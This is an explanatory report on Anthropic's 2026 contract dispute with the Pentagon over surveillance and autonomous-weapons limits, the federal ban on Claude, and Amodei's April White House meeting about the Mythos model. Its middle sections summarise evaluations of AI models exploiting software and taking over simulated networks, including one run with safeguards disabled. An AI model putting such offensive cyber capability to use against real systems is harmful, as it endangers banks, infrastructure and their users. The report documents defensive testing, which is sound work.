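# Dario Amodei's April 2026 visit to the White House and Anthropic's attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration

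## The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon before the visit

On Friday 17 April 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Bessent had announced on social media that the Treasury was complying. Anthropic had since sued the government, naming Bessent as a defendant, and the suit was still pending when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that Bessent had joined the meeting.

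Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The San Francisco company makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh safety against profit. Amodei campaigns publicly for rules on powerful AI.

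The quarrel began at the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) under its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei's hosts in April worked elsewhere in the government. The chief of staff runs the White House staff and can settle disputes between departments on the president's behalf. Treasury officials worry about the safety of the financial system, including its exposure to hackers. Another office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs how federal agencies buy and use technology, so it would have a large say in whether civilian agencies resumed using Claude.

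### Strains in 2025

Relations were poor well before the Pentagon fell out with the company. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to use Trump's main budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the idea "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times op-ed, Quartz reported. He wanted a federal transparency standard, and argued that a ban without one would leave the states unable to act and the country with no policy to fall back on. The ban did not pass.

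In October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending public rules to a company's private advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarized the charge as a claim that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic. An official who believed that would have had little reason to believe Anthropic's warning a few months later that its product was not safe enough for certain military uses.

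Amodei tried to calm things a week after Sacks's post by publishing a long reply that stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on and mentioned that he had met Trump at an energy and AI summit in July, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). On Thursday 4 December he went to Washington to see administration officials and senators of both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, quoted a company spokesperson calling the talks "productive and substantive". The April visit was therefore Amodei's second attempt to repair relations. On the day of the December visit, Anthropic's leaders also held a contract meeting with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's negotiator later cited something they said there to justify blacklisting the company.

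### The contract and the two red lines

The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and in March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work. Pentagon security staff vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

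Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. But Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites press reports that Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

The military's usage policy for Claude allowed things that Anthropic forbids to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. These two exclusions, which became known as Anthropic's red lines, were only contractual promises. Lin recorded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and cannot directly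 see what the military does with Claude.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a further deployment of Claude, on an internal Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. It soon extended the demand to every deployment, including existing ones. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines.

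Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the Pentagon's side of the talks and made its case in public. One argument he made to reporters in February was that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations under them, and a company that adds its own policies on top is doing something "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Michael did want safeguards, but ones "tuned for military applications".

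Michael's practical argument was harder to answer. In a podcast interview summarised in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described putting scenarios to Anthropic one at a time. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator cannot pick out the target by eye. In another, a swarm of drones attacks. Anthropic offered an exception for each. Michael objected that he could not list in advance everything the military might want from AI over the next twenty years. If the military had to negotiate each unforeseen case, even an obliging supplier would have a say in its operations. He said Anthropic's three competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

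A worry about depending on Anthropic was behind this. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid. Michael told the same podcast that the military's reliance on Anthropic then came as a shock, according to Fortune (2026). "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," he said. Court papers describe what looks like the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. The papers also weaken the grievance, since nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to that use of its tools.

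The two sides also disputed what Amodei had said about missiles. A defence official claimed that when the Pentagon raised the scenario of a missile attack, Amodei in effect answered that officials could call Anthropic and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called that "patently false" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported that the company maintained every draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael gave a narrower version in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at the 4 December meeting that it would have to ring them in real time for an exception to a red line. These accounts can be reconciled, since Anthropic could have permitted missile defence in its drafts and still proposed a phone call for exceptions to its red lines. Even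 in Michael's telling, the company conceded the missile case, but the two sides had still not settled who would decide cases that nobody had foreseen.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two lines. On weapons, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current models were "simply not reliable enough" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Amodei said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that it had not taken up the offer. The company's lawyers added that Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for such use. As the manufacturer, Anthropic is well placed to make a claim about reliability, but the objection would no longer apply if the models improved enough.

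Amodei's argument about surveillance was mainly about the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is harmless enough by itself, but powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. Lawmakers had no reason to expect this when they wrote the existing statutes. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

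The Pentagon answered that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted, so a contract need not mention it. But Michael also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", which is close to the practice Amodei had described as legal but objectionable. Anthropic's clause would therefore have restricted a real category of lawful use.

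Michael's point about democracy is strongest here. A company that refuses a lawful practice because Congress has not yet updated the law is substituting its own judgement for Congress's. But a seller can ordinarily refuse a buyer's terms, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Lin noted in March that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude and find another supplier. Amodei had offered more than once to help with the handover.

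### The ultimatum and Trump's order

Hegseth chose to do more than change suppliers. In mid-February an unnamed official told Axios that the Pentagon was close to declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and would make the company "pay a price". The designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude that supplier from certain contracts. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had never applied the designation to an American company.

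Hegseth met Amodei in person on Tuesday 24 February. The fullest account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reported the threat that evening.

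Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are just about compatible, because a department might need a product and distrust the people who make it, which is roughly what Michael said about the Venezuelan raid. According to Heck, however, Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Anthropic's models being insecure or open to tampering, which counts against that reading.

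On Thursday 26 February Amodei refused in public, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and said the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude would get six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

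Shortly after five o'clock, Hegseth followed with a post on X ordering the designation and declaring that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin later explained that, under the two posts, the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a firm that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

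Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, promised to challenge any designation in court and said the company had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the talks.

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended it on the shared federal AI platform that Friday. Bessent announced the Treasury's withdrawal on Monday 2 March, and his staff had lost access by the end of the week. The State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs took similar steps. None of these agencies had its own dispute with Anthropic over weapons or surveillance. When Amodei visited in April, this ban on civilian use was the part of the dispute that the White House could most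 easily relax.

Anthropic had good financial reason to want the government's measures loosened. Before 2026 began, it had expected its public-sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars that year. Private customers were worried too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company told the court that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled within days.

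### Talks after the ban

Michael and Amodei kept trading drafts after Trump's post. In the same days, Michael also helped prepare the Pentagon's formal case against Anthropic.

On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic, once manageable through negotiation, had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He complained of the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, which he had reviewed with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. At 8:48 that evening Anthropic received the formal notice in two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different statute.

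The email is difficult to reconcile with the memorandum, as Lin found. The friendly email might have been sincere if the threatened designation was a bargaining tool, but in that case the memorandum's talk of a hostile company hiding backdoors in its software is hard to take at face value.

How close the sides were is less certain. The email is good evidence because it came from the Pentagon's negotiator, but the court's account doesn't specify which words were still in dispute. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. But a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use. Both accounts could be true, since Michael may have been nearing a text that Hegseth would never have approved.

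Relations worsened further on 4 March, when The Information, a technology news site, published an internal post that Amodei had written to staff in the hours after Trump's order. OpenAI had just announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei called the safeguards in it "safety theater". He also told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

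The next day, 5 March, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the post in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He described the recent conversations with the Pentagon as productive and said Anthropic saw no choice but to sue. Michael announced on X the same day that there was no active negotiation. Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". The leak cannot explain the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it may well have helped to end the talks.

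Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. On 26 March Judge Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's government-wide ban and one of the two designations, and the government appealed on 2 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Quartz (2026) reported on the day of the visit that a federal appeals court in Washington had let the Pentagon's blacklisting stand while the other case continued. When Amodei visited the White House on 17 April, the ban was therefore on hold, but the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its work.

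## Why the Mythos model made Anthropic hard to exclude

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, ten days before the visit, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale because it judged the model too good at hacking. In February Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors. This was reasonable for chatbots, but in the second week of April no other company had shown a model that could do what Mythos did. Officials now also had to consider what such a model could do to American banks, power grids and government computers.

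A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make the software do something its owner never authorised. An attacker needs both. A defender can repair a flaw as soon as someone finds it, but an exploit still helps by proving that the flaw is real and showing how much damage it could do. The same model can therefore help attackers or defenders, and a lot depends on who gets to search for flaws first.

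Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model's hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. These improvements made Mythos better at both repairing software and breaking into it. Anthropic could try to detect and block dangerous requests with safeguards, but it did not yet trust them to contain a model this capable.

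### The restricted release

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software before anyone else had a comparable model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

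Anthropic expected defenders to eventually benefit more than attackers. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos with fuzzers, older programs that feed software random inputs to see what breaks. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers became a standard defensive tool. The danger was in the transition, when attackers might put the new models to use faster than defenders could repair old software.

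Glasswing also made Anthropic awkward to isolate. Microsoft and Amazon are large military suppliers, so enforcing Hegseth's February ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic would have meant ordering some of the country's most important software makers to stop using the best available tool for securing their products.

Unauthorised users got into Mythos soon after its limited release, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, after the White House had opposed an earlier plan to add about 70.

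### What the tests found

Anthropic published its own test results with the announcement. In one experiment, models tried to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took full control of ten fully updated programs, while neither of the two earlier models tested took full control of any.

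Mythos also found flaws that people had missed for decades. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, though Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to use it. More worryingly, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training reportedly asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This was a concern because scarce expertise had always limited the number of capable attackers.

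Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but more than 99% of them were still unfixed, so it withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which would let it prove later that it had them in April. Security experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from that sample to claim thousands of serious flaws.

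Better evidence came within days from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no product to sell. Its first test used self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

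The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network was an easy target, with no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, but that the test could not show how it would perform against good defences. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

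These first results understated what the model that Glasswing partners received could do, because AISI had tested an early version. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), assessing the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen standard tests into one index, which put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI called this a large improvement. Its exact size is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is ahead of the trend.

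Mythos's ability to find flaws was harder to judge, because existing tests had become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for an enormous amount of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

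The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos was tried on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save scarce human time.

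Anthropic held Mythos back mostly because of the better-supported half of its claim, that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability had worried them most.

### Whether the warnings were a sales pitch

Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate. A product too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and a company under a government ban gains if the government needs its product. An expert quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The expert did not doubt some of the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Some people who had raised the alarm also had second thoughts. Rob Wiblin, a podcast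 host whose organisation had released an explainer video about Mythos within days, later said he was "50/50" on whether its hacking abilities had been overstated (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

The expert's complaint was fair on the day of the announcement, but AISI's evaluation addressed much of it. Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos to everyone, but it planned to charge Glasswing participants once their credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. The programme was therefore also a way to introduce an expensive product to some of the world's richest companies, though the product could still be dangerous.

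It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic was using a bargaining tactic, as some suspected. Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials on what Mythos could do in both attack and defence, a company official told Bloomberg, whose report appeared in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The briefings included staff of the government's cybersecurity agency and its AI testing centre. They would make sense if Anthropic wanted help with a risk or if it wanted officials to see what they were missing, and the government had to deal with the model in either case.

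David Sacks was the most useful witness on this question because he had reason to dismiss Anthropic's warnings, having accused the company of fear-mongering in October. On his podcast in April, he again raised the possibility that it was running a "Chicken Little routine", but said he would give it credit this time because the danger was "more on the real side", according to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). He reasoned that as models got better at writing code, they would get better at finding bugs and then at combining them into exploits, which did not depend on trusting Anthropic.

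### How long the lead lasted

If Sacks was right, other companies would soon have the same abilities. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, told a conference in the week of the visit that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. He said Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would follow a year to a year and a half later. If so, Anthropic's bargaining position would weaken quickly, since officials who could wait a few months would have other suppliers. But they would also face more potential attackers, so the time to use Mythos for defence was before then.

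The first rival to Mythos appeared less than two weeks after the visit. On 30 April Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use it. The comparison slightly favoured OpenAI because it was with the early version of Mythos. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, half the rate of the newer version of Mythos. By the summer the gap had narrowed further. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported with AISI that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

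Clark was too cautious about China. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. In November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, the June successor to the model in this dispute.

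The strongest models have since far exceeded April's results. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, took it over in every completed run. Anthropic now sells a more capable model than the one it withheld. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

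### The Treasury and the banks

The Treasury was among the first parts of the government to react. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting there. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the meeting was easier to arrange than the headlines suggested.

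Regulators class all the banks at the meeting as systemically important, which means that serious trouble at one could spread through the financial system. A model that makes skilled hacking easier raises the chance of such trouble, and of several banks being hit at once. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that this was the concern, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic. Foreign authorities reacted similarly. Canada's central bank and finance ministry met that country's banks on the Friday, and financiers at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings the following week worried that models like Mythos could get through existing defences. In May Bessent warned ordinary Americans about AI-driven hacks of their bank accounts, and spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" that other companies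 would soon match (Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*).

Officials warned the banks about Mythos, but also told them to take it seriously and use it to find holes in their own defences, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. By the day of the visit, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing it, and the Treasury, which had dropped Claude in March, was seeking access.

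The White House's public tone also changed. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and defended it as appropriate. He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and tied any wider release to better safeguards. Hassett may have been claiming some credit for the government, but he was describing a company that cooperated on national security while the Pentagon still had it blacklisted.

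## The meeting of 17 April: how it was arranged, who attended and what was said

The White House and Anthropic each issued a short statement on the afternoon of the meeting, and neither named the officials who took part. Almost everything else known about it comes from people who spoke anonymously to Axios, CNN, Bloomberg and the Associated Press, and some of these sources had an interest in how the meeting looked.

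### How the dispute reached Wiles

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, people on both sides already wanted to restart talks. On 26 March Axios reported that some government leaders privately wanted Anthropic's AI for fighting and for cyber defence, and that people close to Amodei were pressing him and the Pentagon to talk again quietly. Anthropic was also warning officials in private that the next big advance in AI would make both hacking and defence against it far more powerful. Axios speculated that the investor Brad Gerstner, who advised Amodei and had helped design Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, could act as a go-between. Anthropic might then donate to the scheme as part of a settlement. Axios did not claim that anyone had tried this.

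Anthropic had meanwhile brought in people the administration knew. Gold and Treene reported for CNN in *CEO of blacklisted Anthropic and White House hold ‘productive’ discussions on AI* that the company had recently hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm where Wiles had worked for years. A public filing lists the firm's task as advocacy on Department of War procurement. Two weeks before the February ban, Anthropic had also appointed to its board Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

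The Ballard contract and Wiles's past at the firm are public record, but it is only a guess that they led to the meeting. CNN did not claim that Ballard arranged it, and Wiles had other reasons to see Amodei. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of how the meeting came about, since the company was paying for help with Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic also increased its federal lobbying spending to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It disclosed lobbying on subjects including Defense Department procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy". It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, which included the visit, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury (Axios' *Anthropic ramps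 up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

A Trump adviser gave Axios the most direct explanation of how the matter came to Wiles. "Everyone's complaining," the adviser said. "There's all this drama." Wiles was to hear Amodei out, decide which of the claims were nonsense and start planning a way forward. On this account, the chief of staff stepped in to settle a quarrel between departments over a supplier.

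Two months later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put more weight on Bessent's role. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy, but she was receptive to his worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and this helped to reopen contact with the company. The two explanations are compatible. The adviser did not say what the complaints were, but the Treasury had an obvious one, since its secretary was urging banks to use Mythos while his department was still trying to get it. As the president's AI adviser, David Sacks might once have handled such a problem, but he had left that job.

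Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI models, and his interest came largely from the banks. On Tuesday 14 April, a week after he and Powell summoned the bank chiefs, he argued at a Wall Street Journal event that the United States was three to six months ahead in AI and singled out Mythos, according to The Edge Singapore. He later described himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy" (Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*).

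A source familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios that he joined the meeting to make sure "everyone is on the same page". The source said Bessent understood that Anthropic was a private company but saw a role for government. Some colleagues came to resent his part in AI policy. Axios reported that by June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, believed the Treasury had become too involved.

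Talks about Mythos had begun before Wiles and Amodei met. On the same Tuesday as Bessent's remarks, OMB emailed agencies to say it was preparing protections so that they could use the model. On Thursday, the White House and Anthropic were already actively discussing its deployment in the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

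### Who was in the room

Two wrong dates for the meeting have been published. The Next Web's *Trump says Anthropic Pentagon deal is ‘possible’* gave "Friday 18 April", but 18 April was a Saturday. Business Today (2026) gave 17 March, three weeks before Anthropic announced the model that the meeting was largely about.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Amodei had met "senior administration officials", and Reuters photographed him arriving. The White House confirmed that it had hosted Anthropic.

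The evidence that Wiles and Bessent attended is anonymous but good. Two sources familiar with the meeting told CNN that Amodei had met Wiles. People familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the talks were sensitive, told Bloomberg the same (Cook, Bleiberg and Murphy, *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos AI model access*). At first, the only source for Bessent's attendance was Axios, which cited people briefed on the meeting. Reuters credited Axios for it in a report that Arab News carried as *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together* (2026). Axios's later accounts of Bessent's role make his attendance more believable.

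The full list of participants is unknown. Bloomberg described Wiles as "among those" present, so other officials may have attended. Amodei may also have brought colleagues, since Trump later said that "they" had come to the White House. It is unclear how long the meeting lasted and whether anyone from the Pentagon was there.

### What each side wanted

Before the meeting on Friday 17 April, Axios called it a breakthrough in Amodei's effort to end his fight with the Pentagon. It told readers to "expect a deal" because Anthropic had hired "key Trumpworld consultants". The meeting was supposed to help bring about that deal.

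Bloomberg reported that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, and that the talks could lead to major agencies using it. According to the Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, Wiles "sounded out" Amodei about the model. Before the meeting, a White House official told the Associated Press that the administration was talking to advanced AI companies about their models and the security of software. The official added that any new technology would need a period of technical evaluation before the government used it. An official gave CNN a similar account. Neither account presented the meeting as a way to settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

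White House officials had reason to describe the meeting that way, because calling it a peace negotiation would have suggested that the president's staff were reopening a decision that Trump and Hegseth had forcefully announced. But their account fits what the government was doing that week. The Treasury was seeking Mythos, OMB was preparing for agencies to have it, and Axios' sources had described active talks about it the day before.

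Mythos was central even to Axios's report of peace talks between Anthropic and the administration. A source close to the negotiations told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the model's advances, and "a gift to China". That is an argument for the government to buy from Anthropic regardless of what happened at the Pentagon.

Amodei probably wanted to end the Pentagon dispute, as Anthropic's lobbying suggests. But the evidence that the White House held the meeting for that purpose is weak. The White House wanted Mythos, and Amodei had good reason to discuss it even if the dispute remained unresolved.

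### Keeping the Pentagon dispute separate

After the meeting, a source familiar with the negotiations told Axios that both sides had gone in wanting to "wall off" the Pentagon fight from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. The source expected the next steps to be about how other departments would work with Mythos. This is one anonymous account, and the source did not say whether anyone raised the Pentagon fight at the meeting. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* also predicted that any deal would go through civilian agencies and exclude the Defense Department.

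The courts had made this separation possible by putting Trump's order on hold. The Treasury could start using Mythos without Trump withdrawing the order or Hegseth withdrawing the designation.

This suited the White House because Wiles could help the Treasury without overruling the defence secretary, the government's lawyers could go on defending the designation, and Trump did not have to admit a mistake. It was still a big change of course. The White House had at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials realised that they could not shut the company out for long once agencies began testing Mythos.

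The arrangement could let Anthropic regain civilian customers without giving up its red lines. It also matched what the company had been telling its other customers. In his statement of 5 March, Amodei had argued that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. If the Treasury and other departments adopted Mythos, they would likewise be treating the Pentagon's objection as a matter for the Pentagon alone.

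Separate talks were safer for Anthropic, but they gave the Pentagon less reason to settle. Mythos was the company's best leverage, and it could have withheld the model from the whole government until the Pentagon lifted the designation. That would have put more pressure on Hegseth, but it would also have denied the Treasury a defensive tool during what Anthropic itself called a dangerous period, and confirmed Emil Michael's fear that a supplier could use its technology to control the government.

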